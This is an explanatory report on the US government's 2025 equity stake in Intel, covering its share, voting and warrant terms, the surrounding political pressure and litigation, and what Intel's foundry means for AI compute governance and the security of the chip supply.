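# The US Government's Stake in Intel and What It Means for Governing AI Compute

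## Why chip factories matter for governing AI, and where Intel fits

On August 22, 2025, the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million new shares of Intel, the California chipmaker, at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion purchase gave the Department of Commerce about 9.9% of the company. According to Intel's announcement, the money came from existing government awards, with $5.7 billion from factory grants that had not yet been paid and $3.2 billion from an award for making secure military chips.

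### Compute governance

The purchase matters for AI because training and running the most capable AI systems takes enormous numbers of specialized chips. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting those chips ("compute" is short for computing power). Tim Hwang wrote about the idea as early as 2018, but the framework comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They disagree a good deal about which of the policies they describe would be desirable, but they agree on why compute is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI.

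A developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, and a government could in principle act on any of them. But data and algorithms copy at almost no cost. Once somebody has downloaded a research paper, taking the original off the web changes nothing, and when the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, it failed. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues point to four properties that make them governable:

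- Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a large one when the paper appeared, draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling. A building with that load needs permits and a grid connection, and satellites can usually photograph it.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep other people off it, in the last resort by unplugging it.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each performs.
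- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which one or two companies carry out steps that hardly anyone else can.

Concentration strengthens the rest. If hundreds of factories could make leading-edge chips (those made with the newest manufacturing processes), a government would have to watch all of them to know how many such chips exist and who has them. Watching two or three looks manageable. This is why factories, and therefore shares in a company that owns some, matter to AI policy.

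The paper describes three ways these properties make compute useful for governing AI. Visibility is knowing who can build what. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later rescinded, required companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters to the government. Allocation is changing who gets compute, as when a government buys chip time for university researchers who could not otherwise afford it. Enforcement is making AI developers follow the rules. One proposal is to build chips so that only a certain number can be linked together, which would physically limit the size of an unauthorized training run.

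Governing AI through chips has known weaknesses. Governments can find a data center without knowing what is running inside it, and some narrow but dangerous models need little compute. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year and expects a capability that is expensive now to be about ten times cheaper within twelve months. Ball counts compute governance among the approaches that have shortcomings during the transition to advanced AI. The efficiency objection seems strongest against attempts to restrict an existing capability permanently. It is weaker at the frontier, where developers have so far used each efficiency gain to build more capable systems and have kept buying chips.

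### From a design file to a data center

An Nvidia AI accelerator, a chip built for training and running AI models, starts as a set of design files. Nvidia owns no factory to make the chips, yet Sastry and colleagues, using figures from 2021 to 2023, estimated that it held over 90% of the market for data center GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator). Google, Amazon and Microsoft now also design their own accelerators. Nearly all of these designers are American, so the US government can act at this step by requiring a license to sell abroad any design above a certain performance.

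The files then go to a foundry, a business that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. For leading-edge accelerators, this is almost always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. The foundry prints the finest layers of the circuit onto a silicon wafer with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to the paper, TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for processes labeled 10 nanometers and below in 2020, and Samsung held the rest. (These labels once measured features on the chip but now only name generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) Rivals cannot enter quickly, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government has more ways to intervene here than at most steps. It can subsidize a factory, stop the export of machines that a rival's factory needs, or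 buy shares in a manufacturer, as the US did with Intel.

A fast processor is of little use without memory close by to supply it with data. Most high-end accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Memory of every kind is now scarce. *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) describes a global shortage, caused largely by the building of AI data centers, that is severe enough to hurt sales of personal computers. Governments can license exports of memory, as they do exports of processors.

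Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one working accelerator. TSMC leads in this too, and Intel sells a competing method called EMIB. A packaging plant would be a sensible place to start the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss, because it is the first place where finished accelerators can be counted.

Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro mount accelerators in racks, together with general-purpose processors and networking equipment. After that, the hardware can change hands many times, and a government that wants to track it depends on sales records and checks on buyers, or on some way to get a chip's location from the chip itself. The last stage is the data center. Outside China, most of the data centers able to train large models belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent much of their capacity to other companies. A government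 can require these cloud providers to verify their customers and report unusually large jobs, and it can grant or delay building permits for data centers.

Companies further along the chip supply chain know more about how chips are used, but there are many more of them to supervise. The few foundries know whose designs they are making and how many wafers they have shipped, but not which AI models will eventually run on the chips. Cloud companies know their customers and can see how much compute each one uses, but some chips never reach them. Control over a factory is therefore mainly control over how many chips exist and who receives them first.

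### Where Intel stands in late 2026

Unlike Nvidia, Intel both designs chips and manufactures them, which puts it on the chain in several places.

Intel is a small seller of AI accelerators. In October 2024, its chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, told investors that Gaudi, its main accelerator line, would miss a sales target of $500 million for the year. TSMC makes the latest version, Gaudi 3, so it does not depend on Intel's factories. According to *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026), Intel still sells Gaudi 3 but will use Falcon Shores, a chip it once meant to sell, only for internal testing. Samples of a different chip, code-named Crescent Island, were due to reach customers in the second half of 2026, with another, Jaguar Shores, to follow in the longer term.

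In October 2026 Intel renamed its Crescent Island AI accelerator the GPU D-series and published its specifications. Intel intends it for inference, which means running models that are already trained. It performs up to 1.3 petaflops, or 1.3 thousand trillion operations per second, at 8-bit precision. It carries up to 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in laptops and phones, instead of scarce high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* gives a theoretical 17.5 petaflops for each of the 72 Rubin chips in one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, about thirteen times as much. Intel's card is air-cooled and fits in an ordinary server, so it may well find buyers, but even controlling every one of these cards would give a government very little of the world's AI compute.

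An AI server needs general-purpose processors to move data, schedule work and keep the accelerators busy. AI agents add to this work because they search, call other programs and run code between calls to the model. Intel's Xeon processors do this work, and demand for them has exceeded supply. Intel's Data Center and AI division, which also sells accelerators and custom chips, had revenue of $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Martin reports that this was 78% more than a year earlier and the division's fastest growth in fifteen years. Intel reported revenue of $16.9 billion for the division in all of 2025.

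Intel sells a lot of processors, but it is not a gatekeeper, because a buyer it refused could go to another supplier. AMD's processors use the same x86 instruction set and run the same software. Martin (2026), in *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*, cites Mercury Research figures that put Intel's share of x86 processors, for PCs and servers together, under 70% for the first time since 1995. Nvidia also makes its own server processor, the Vera in Vera Rubin.

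Intel could matter most to compute governance as a foundry, but that is also where its position is least certain. Intel describes itself as the only company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge logic chips in the United States. Its current leading-edge process is 18A, and the next is 14A. Converge Digest reported that a new factory in Arizona, Fab 52, was running 18A by the autumn of 2025. So far, the foundry's revenue comes overwhelmingly from Intel itself. Intel Foundry reported revenue of $6.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of transactions between its own divisions in its consolidated accounts. That leaves roughly $0.4 billion, about 6%, from outside customers.

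Intel announced its first outside customer for 18A only on November 18, 2026, when Lip-Bu Tan, its chief executive since March 2025, disclosed the deal at a conference in Austin without naming the customer (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). The customer will use 18A-P, a refined version of the process. 18A-P entered risk production, the trial stage before volume manufacturing, in June, and Intel has given neither the size of the order nor a date for volume production (박, 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*). Also on November 18, Microsoft announced that it would use Intel's EMIB packaging for chips of its own design, under a separate agreement. The 18A-P contract shows that an outside customer trusts the process enough to sign, but it is hard to say how much more it proves, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether the chip is an AI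 accelerator.

The evidence for 14A is thinner. In October Intel brought its process design kit to version 0.9. The kit is the set of files and rules a customer needs to lay out a chip for that process. Intel named no new outside customer for high-volume production in its third-quarter results (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*), although Tan told investors that talks with several potential customers were going well. Those talks matter because Tan has said that Intel needs a major outside customer to keep developing advanced manufacturing processes as it traditionally has. Intel also canceled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*), so an outside customer's chips may have to compete with Intel's own for room on the production lines.

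The government was funding these factories well before it owned any of Intel. The CHIPS Act of 2022 funds semiconductor manufacturing and research in the United States. It supports manufacturers mainly through grants, which the Commerce Department pays out as a company reaches agreed milestones. In 2024 the department awarded Intel a grant of about $7.9 billion. Intel also won $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a CHIPS Act program to make trusted chips for the US military. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of the first award, and that month the government put everything still unpaid from the two awards toward buying its 9.9% stake. Intel has since completed a $23 billion public share offering, according to Blackwood, so the government's percentage will have fallen unless it bought more shares.

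The government could already use grants, export licenses and reporting rules before it became a shareholder, and each acts on a known part of the supply chain. Which of those parts can the government influence by owning part of Intel?

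## What the stake lets the government do at Intel

Owning part of Intel gives the US government no formal say over which customers Intel's factories serve, how many chips they make or where those chips go. The Purchase Agreement, the contract that created the stake, mostly covers payment for the shares and limits on what the Commerce Department may do with them. Officials have still influenced Intel, and they began doing so before the government owned any shares.

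### Two blocks of shares

The government's 433.3 million shares come in two blocks. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 25, the company's notice to investors about the contract, Intel exchanged 274.6 million shares for $5.695 billion in factory grants, which the government agreed to pay early. That is $20.74 a share. A third party holds the other 158.7 million shares in escrow and releases them at $20 each as the government pays Intel $3.175 billion under Secure Enclave, the program for secure military chips. The total for both blocks is $8.87 billion, an average of $20.47 a share.

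The first block changed hands on August 27, 2025, when Intel received the full $5.695 billion for it. The second is leaving escrow slowly. Intel's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) lists 143 million shares still in escrow on June 27, 2026, so only about 15.7 million had been released, for some $315 million. Intel must sell the rest at $20 each however high the market price goes, so its accounts treat a rise in the share price as a loss on those shares. That loss was $13.6 billion in the first half of 2026, out of a net loss of $14.8 billion, according to Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

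If shares remain in escrow when Intel's eligibility for Secure Enclave money ends, the government gets half of them free and Intel cancels the other half. This applies whatever the reason for the missing payments, even if the government failed to pay. For each share in escrow, the government gains the market price minus $20 if it pays and half the market price if it doesn't. Below $40 a share, a government that cared only about money would do better by not paying. This is a strange term for Intel to have accepted, although its shares have lately traded above $40 and the military presumably wants the chips.

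The commonly cited figure of 9.9% for the government's stake was slightly too high from the start. It divides all 433.3 million of the government's shares by the number outstanding in June 2025, before Intel had issued any of them. Including them in the total lowers the stake to about 9.0%. Intel then issued more stock to other holders, and in August 2026 it sold new shares to the public at $95 each, none of which the government bought. The $23 billion that Intel raised matches a sale of 242 million shares, which would leave about 5.29 billion outstanding. Based on the June count of escrowed shares, the government now has about 5.5% of Intel in shares it has fully paid for, or about 8.0% including those in escrow. Intel does not count escrowed shares as outstanding, so 5.5% is probably the better measure of the government's share of the votes.

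### Votes that go to the board

The government received ordinary common stock in Intel, which carries voting rights, but the Commerce Department must vote for every director and proposal that Intel's board recommends and against any that the board does not. People still often describe the stake as non-voting. Days before the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CNBC that the government would hold non-voting shares, as Fortune (2025) reported.

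The department may vote as it wishes on:

- any action by Intel that would violate the Purchase Agreement or the warrant that came with it;
- any attempt to end, unwind or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government;
- anything that would seriously harm Intel's ability to meet its obligations under those two documents.

The department also never has to vote in a way that breaks the law. The widest exception is the one for Intel's relationship with the government. For example, the department could surely vote against a merger if the partner wanted Intel to stop making military chips. It is less clear whether the exception would cover a proposal that officials merely disliked.

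Even with no restrictions, 5.5% of the votes would rarely decide a shareholder vote. Shareholders vote on matters such as directors, mergers and executive pay, not on which customers get wafers, so the government could not use its votes to send chips to one AI developer or keep them from another.

In practice the voting duty mainly helps Intel's directors, because the government would have to vote its shares against an investor who tried to replace them. Intel warned its other shareholders that the arrangement would reduce their influence. The government has no seat on the board, as Fortune (2025) reported when the deal was announced, and no right to company information beyond what other shareholders receive.

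The department could not sell any shares for the first year. Since late August 2026 it has been able to sell shares not held in escrow, but only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells to many investors. It therefore cannot sell the whole stake to one favored buyer, such as a large AI company.

These limits may not bind the government firmly. The department can amend the agreement on its own to comply with later changes in federal law, so Congress could loosen the limits. Intel also warned investors that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain."

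### The warrant: a price on selling the foundry

The government also holds a warrant to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%, and the warrant expires in August 2030.

The warrant makes selling the foundry expensive for Intel's other shareholders, because it would let the government buy 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel gave up control of the foundry. Had Intel done so in early November 2026, when its shares stood at about $55, the government could have bought $13.2 billion of stock for $4.8 billion, a gain of $8.4 billion. In June, with the shares at about $140, the gain would have been $28.9 billion. The price had already fallen a long way before October 29, when Intel's weak forecast cut it by more than another 20% (Wheatley, 2026, *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance*).

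| Date | Intel share price | Value of the government's shares outside escrow | Gain from the warrant if Intel gave up the foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | about $140 | $40.6 billion | $28.9 billion |
| August 10, 2026 | $97.52 | $28.3 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Early November 2026 | about $55 | $16.0 billion | $8.4 billion |

(The warrant figures are slightly too high, because issuing so many cheap shares would itself lower the price.)

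A penalty of $8.4 billion is about 3% of Intel's market value at $55 a share. That is enough to discourage a sale with modest benefits, but a board that expected a much larger gain could still sell. The penalty also shrinks as Intel's share price falls, and disappears at $20 or below, yet investors would be most likely to demand a sale when the price is low. When the deal was new, President Trump valued the government's shares at about $11 billion, or roughly $25 each. At that price, the warrant would have cost the other shareholders only about $1.3 billion.

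Only a change in the foundry's ownership triggers the warrant. If Intel kept the whole foundry but stopped developing 14A, its next leading-edge process, or left a factory half built, the warrant would not let the government buy more shares. Those decisions could affect the supply of AI chips as much as a change of ownership would.

### What the government gave up

Intel's original grant agreement, signed in November 2024, gave the Commerce Department more direct power over the factories than the stake does. It set milestones for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. If Intel missed the final deadline for one of them, the department could withhold payments or cancel part of the award.

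On August 27, 2025, the day the share deal closed, the two sides amended that agreement. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 29, they removed the milestones after Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, about the size of the whole award. They also removed workforce requirements that went beyond existing law and the government's right to a share of each project's cash flow above a set level.

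Some limits on Intel remain. It cannot freely expand chip manufacturing in certain foreign countries, including China, or do joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities. It cannot sell control of the company to a "foreign entity of concern," the CHIPS Act's term for companies tied to a few rival governments. It also cannot spend grant money on dividends, share buybacks or facilities abroad. If Intel breaks these rules, the department may be able to reclaim some or all of the money.

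Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called this a bad trade in a letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She argued that the old award had bought a promise of more than $100 billion in American factories, with enforceable milestones, and that the new deal released Intel from building them. In return the government got risky shares and no independent vote. Warren does not object to public ownership as such. In 2022 she and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed requiring the department to take warrants, shares or senior debt in exchange for CHIPS Act money.

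Lutnick defended the deal by arguing that the previous administration had already committed the money, so taxpayers might as well get something for it. "We should get an equity stake for our money," he told CNBC. He also said that Tan had not wanted the grants as handouts, according to Calcalist. The investment has done well so far. Even after Intel's shares fell in the autumn, the price of about $55 was some 170% above what the government paid.

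That profit does not rebut Warren's point, which was about factories. By the end of June 2025, Intel had earned and requested another $850 million on top of the $2.2 billion already paid. The government therefore paid roughly $4.8 billion before Intel had met the conditions for it, and gave up the power to withhold that money. Warren is right about this. But the letter goes too far in saying "no meaningful strings attached," because the limits on China and on foreign control survive, and Intel could have to repay money if it breaks them. Those limits restrict what Intel does abroad and don't require it to build anything in the United States.

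It is hard to know how much the milestones helped get new factories built, but they did not guarantee it. In July 2025, while the old agreement was still in force, Tan announced that Intel was slowing construction in Ohio to match demand. The government's main remedy was to stop paying, which would have hurt a company it wanted to keep in business.

The Purchase Agreement gives the government no veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving production abroad, though the government could have asked for one. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the government took a single "golden share" in the American company that lets it veto such decisions. Fortune (2025) compared that deal with the plan for Intel. A similar share in Intel would have let officials block the cancellation of a factory without holding a large stake.

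### Influence outside the contract

The terms do not explain why Intel signed. On August 5, 2025, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about Tan's investments in Chinese companies. Two days later, Trump called on Tan to resign. Tan met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the Oval Office on August 11. Trump later said he had told Tan that the United States should be given 10% of Intel, and that Tan had said he would consider it.

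Court records obtained by WIRED and described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) show that David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, spoke to Intel's chief financial officer that month. According to Intel's notes of the call, Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. A summary for the directors records that Shapiro accepted the board's right to refuse, but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also urged Intel to consider what the administration's goodwill could be worth, for instance in its dealings with customers.

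Intel's board minutes describe the proposed terms as not "attractive to the company" in their current form. The directors approved the deal two days later. The minutes give only Intel's side, and the Commerce Department did not respond to WIRED's questions, but it is hard to see the deal as an ordinary sale of stock.

The government could put this pressure on Intel in August 2025 because officials had unpaid grants to withhold and the president was willing to attack the company's chief executive in public. That power did not come from the stake, since the government did not yet own any shares.

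The best evidence of influence since then is that Tan called Lutnick before announcing the August 2026 share sale, as reported in Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). According to people familiar with the matter, the government chose not to buy shares, but Lutnick approved of the idea. The published terms of the Purchase Agreement did not require his approval.

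The call may have been routine, since companies often sound out a large investor before selling stock. But Lutnick also heads the department that licenses chip exports and pays out the Secure Enclave money. An ordinary fund manager who disliked the sale could have sold Intel's shares, while Lutnick had several other ways to make trouble for the company, and Tan would have known it. Nobody has reported what Tan would have done if Lutnick had objected, so there isn't enough evidence to call this control.

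### Paisner v. Tan

In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sues Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department on the company's behalf, asking the court to undo the whole arrangement. He argues that the CHIPS Act provides for grants and loan guarantees, and that the contract is void because neither that act nor any other law lets the government take shares in a public company like Intel.

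The complaint also alleges that the directors "caved to the government's extortion" and gave away stock for money that Intel had already earned or had a right to receive. It says they gained personally because the voting duty protects their seats. Paisner adds that Intel's law firm, Skadden, had a conflict of interest because it had promised $100 million of free legal work for causes the government supported, including work for the Commerce Department.

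Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Immediate release had some value for the $4.8 billion that still depended on milestones, so Paisner's claim that Intel got nothing fits the $850 million Intel had already earned much better. Warren concluded from the same contract that the government got nothing.

Whether the government had legal authority to take the shares does not depend on whether Intel's directors liked the price. Intel warned investors in August 2025 that a court or Congress could later find the deal unauthorized or void.

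Paisner filed the suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery in March 2026. The Commerce Department moved it to federal court in Delaware on April 10, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel has asked the court to dismiss the suit, and a judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026. If Paisner wins, the government could lose its shares and the warrant. It might not get the old milestones back, since the two sides removed them in a separate amendment.

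## Whether Intel's factories make the supply of AI chips more secure

A war, a blockade or a major earthquake in Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced AI accelerators. TSMC makes nearly all of them, and as of December 2026 it runs its 3-nanometer and newer processes only in Taiwan. Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometer process, so the latest chips depend almost entirely on Taiwan. This dependence will ease slowly. According to the City of Phoenix, Arizona will have around 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips once the company finishes the factories it has announced. Nearly all the rest would be in Taiwan.

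Intel's factories are one way to reduce this risk. TSMC's Arizona site is another, and it has made more progress with AI chips.

### Intel and TSMC on American soil

TSMC's first Arizona factory has run N4, a 4-nanometer-class process, in high volume since late 2024. TSMC reports that the factory's yield, the share of chips that work, is comparable to that of its factories in Taiwan. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell accelerators, the generation before Rubin, made at the Phoenix site. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the target for 3-nanometer production in the second factory is the second half of 2027, and the target for the N2 and A16 processes in the third is the end of the decade.

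TSMC finished the second building in 2025, so about two years will pass between completing it and shipping chips in volume. TSMC was due to start moving equipment into that building in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third factory in September 2027, as Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. On December 4, 2026, TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory, for which it has given no production date. At the ceremony, President Trump put the company's Arizona investment at $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that it is still $265 billion.

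Intel's 18A is a newer generation than N4, so Intel currently runs the most advanced process in the United States. It uses that process mostly for its own processors.

Published capacity figures are poor. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, a secondary source that relies on the research firm TrendForce, gives 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month for TSMC's first Arizona factory and a target of 50,000 for the second. Intel does not publish a figure for 18A.

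| | Intel in the United States | TSMC in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Newest process in production | 18A | N4 |
| Wafers a month | Not published | 10,000 to 30,000, according to PolicyRisk |
| AI chips | Server processors; no known high-volume accelerator | Blackwell wafers for Nvidia |
| Advanced packaging | New Mexico | First plant in early construction |
| Process research | Oregon | Taiwan, with a research center planned in Arizona |
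| Public money | $7.9 billion for factories and up to $3.2 billion for military chips, now tied to shares | $6.6 billion grant |
| Construction conditions | None left | Milestones and a final deadline |
| Ownership | Public company; the US government has about 5.5% of the shares outstanding | TSMC subsidiary; no US government shares |
| Taiwan's technology rules | Do not apply | Overseas factories must trail those in Taiwan |

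Taiwanese officials said in late 2025 that TSMC must keep its overseas factories two generations behind its most advanced process in Taiwan. TSMC's own schedule also has Arizona lagging, with volume production of A14, the generation after N2, targeted for 2028, while Arizona may not reach N2 until about 2030. TSMC does plan to bring A14 to Phoenix eventually, and Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) quotes AMD chief executive Lisa Su as hoping to be among the first to use it there.

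The best argument for supporting Intel is probably that it develops its manufacturing processes in Oregon. If Taiwan were cut off, Intel could continue that work, while TSMC's Arizona factories could keep running their existing processes but would lose access to the laboratories that develop new ones.

The government has attracted a lot of investment from TSMC without buying any of its shares. TSMC's CHIPS Act grant is worth $6.6 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive. The company made its latest commitment, of $100 billion, in July 2026 after a trade deal between the US and Taiwan, according to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the CHIPS Act programs. Under that deal, the US cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. In return, Taiwan promised $250 billion of direct investment in the US and another $250 billion in credit guarantees, Tom's Hardware reported. TSMC's chief executive,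 C.C. Wei, said the company was building the new factories because of demand from American customers, so it is hard to know how much of the investment was due to the tariffs.

The federal government also offers a 35% tax credit for advanced chip factories. It covers only those that begin construction by December 31, 2026, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. TSMC broke ground on its fifth factory less than four weeks before the deadline, which may have influenced the timing.

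### If Taiwan's output stopped

A wafer made in Phoenix still has to go through advanced packaging, which TSMC does for AI accelerators mainly in Taiwan. A Blackwell die (one of the chips cut from the wafer) may therefore travel from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging and come back as a finished product. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026.

A rough calculation shows why packaging matters. A standard wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest size that current lithography machines can print. If two-thirds of them work and each accelerator needs two, as Blackwell does, one wafer supplies enough dies for 20 accelerators. At 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, TSMC's first Arizona factory could supply dies for 200,000 to 600,000 accelerators a month if it made nothing else.

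The factory also makes many other chips. Apple says it is producing more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. If each were about 100 square millimeters, the size of a phone processor, they would require around 14,000 wafers a month. Some are for watches and are probably smaller, so the true number is likely lower, but Apple must be using a large part of the factory. In an emergency, the government could prioritize AI chips over Apple's orders. But the AI dies would pile up in Phoenix unless someone in the US or another safe country could package them, and most of the memory would still have to come from South Korea.

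Intel could not quickly replace TSMC's wafers. Moving a chip design to another foundry means adapting it to the new process, which usually takes more than a year for a large accelerator. In the first months after a cutoff of TSMC's supply, Intel's factories would supply server processors but probably almost no accelerator dies. Nobody publishes US accelerator demand in wafers, so any figure for the share of it that Intel or TSMC could meet over a longer period would be a guess.

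Packaging may be the more useful service Intel can offer. Its EMIB method joins dies through small silicon bridges set into the base, and Intel sells it to customers whose dies come from other foundries. In principle, Intel could package dies from TSMC's Arizona factory without sending them to Asia. The customer would have to redesign the package first, so this would work much better if planned in advance than if improvised in response to a war.

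Commerce Department officials are urging Intel to expand its packaging plant in New Mexico, but GAO found that the department has also canceled or paused the awards under its national packaging program. This was part of wider cuts to chip research, in which the department canceled $7.8 billion of awards from an $11 billion fund. GAO warned that without a detailed plan to rebuild these programs, the US could remain reliant on other countries.

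### Finding customers for Intel

A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, much of it for machines that lose value even when idle. Engineers raise yields by processing many wafers and studying what went wrong, so a foundry with few customers improves slowly. Chip designers are also reluctant to commit a product to a process few others have used. This is why Tan has tied the future of Intel's most advanced processes to finding a major outside customer.

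US officials have tried to find customers for Intel's factories. On July 10, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported a link between Apple's tariff talks and its use of Intel, which 龙 summarizes in *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”*. In the summer of 2025 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, went to Washington to argue against a planned 100% tariff on imported semiconductors. Apple won an exemption and promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars more in the US. Government officials told the Journal that Trump and Lutnick had also asked Cook in their meetings to have Intel make some of Apple's chips.

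A request made during tariff talks is hard to ignore, but it is weaker than a condition. Hess (2026), in *Trump admin reportedly urged Apple to procure chips from Intel*, goes further, suggesting that Apple may have avoided the tariff partly by agreeing to work with Intel. The officials' account, as 龙 reports it, does not establish that.

This pressure came from the power to set tariffs and did not depend on the government's shares, but the shares give officials another reason to use that power. When Trump announced in June 2026 that Apple would work with Intel, he boasted in the same post that the government's stake was worth $60 billion, according to CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*.

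It is unclear what Apple has signed. *The Trump administration may have pushed Apple to make a chip-making deal* (Sellers, 2026) describes a preliminary agreement for Intel to make Apple-designed processors, such as the basic M-series chips in Macs and iPads. *President Trump claims Apple has agreed to buy chips from Intel* (Wheatley, 2026) expects Intel to make only a small fraction of Apple's chips. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo had earlier said the talks concerned Intel's 18A-P process, with mass production by 2027. That would be consistent with Apple being the still-unnamed customer for the 18A-P contract.

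None of these Apple chips is an AI accelerator. An Apple order could still help AI developers indirectly by giving Intel practice and possibly freeing some of TSMC's crowded production lines for accelerators. But most of those lines are in Taiwan, so the extra accelerators would do little to make the supply more secure.

Nvidia's arrangement is firmer, but it did not commit Nvidia to making its accelerators, the chips that matter most here, in Intel's factories. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest $5 billion in Intel and buy custom data center processors from it. Intel's executives have since said that Nvidia's money, along with the government's and $2 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank, helped spare the company deep cuts in capital spending. The title of 龙's article refers to pressure on both Nvidia and Apple, but the article describes a specific request only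 to Apple.

Elon Musk's SpaceX has the vaguest plan. In April 2026 it announced that Intel would join Terafab, its project to design, make and package very powerful chips on a large scale. Terafab could eventually bring Intel a great many AI chips to make, but no order, price or starting date has been published. The only outside foundry work that Intel or its customers have described as under contract is the 18A-P deal and Microsoft's separate agreement to use EMIB packaging.

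The Journal also reported that officials follow Intel's progress closely. Tan travels to Washington about once a month and regularly updates Lutnick by phone on customers and business. Bill Frauenhofer, a former investment banker who oversees chips at the Commerce Department, hears from Intel's finance chief every quarter, and members of Frauenhofer's team visit Intel to check on new manufacturing technology.

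Officials may well learn more from these conversations than they did from formal reports, but outsiders have less to check. GAO found that the department no longer requires Intel to report progress on the milestones it dropped. Other companies with CHIPS Act grants must still prove they have met each milestone before the department pays them, and may have to return money if they miss a project's final deadline.

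### Losses in the foundry and a delay in Ohio

Intel Foundry is still losing a lot of money. It lost $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.1 billion in the second, its tenth quarterly loss in a row, bringing its total losses since the start of 2024 to $28 billion (Lapedus, *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*). It lost another $1.9 billion in the third quarter (Hsiao 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*).

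The foundry's finances are improving. Its loss fell from about 44% of its revenue in the first quarter to 28% in the third, and Intel has cut the cost of 18A by 40%. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports that the foundry's revenue was 58% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. But nearly all of that revenue comes from other parts of Intel, so the improvement mostly reflects demand for Intel's own processors. Intel could keep its factories busy this way for years without becoming a real alternative to TSMC for companies that design AI accelerators.

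Intel's largest planned expansion was in Ohio. The first factory there was supposed to open in 2025, but in February of that year Intel moved the date to 2030 or 2031, and Tan later slowed construction again. Semafor reported that some of the money from the August 2026 share sale is for this project. Earlier that year Intel had signaled that it would not raise more capital without clear demand from foundry customers, so the sale may mean that it had private commitments by then. When the Commerce Department dropped the milestones, it declared all six of Intel's projects complete, including the unfinished one in Ohio.

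Scott Lincicome, a trade lawyer at the libertarian Cato Institute, told the Journal that White House involvement in the decisions of companies like Apple and Nvidia could set a bad precedent, especially if Intel never fixes its foundry. He also warned that government favor helps a company only while things go well, because politicians work to short timetables. That is a serious problem for a business whose factories take five years or more to build. The warning is untested because the administration that bought the shares is still in office and the shares are worth far more than it paid.

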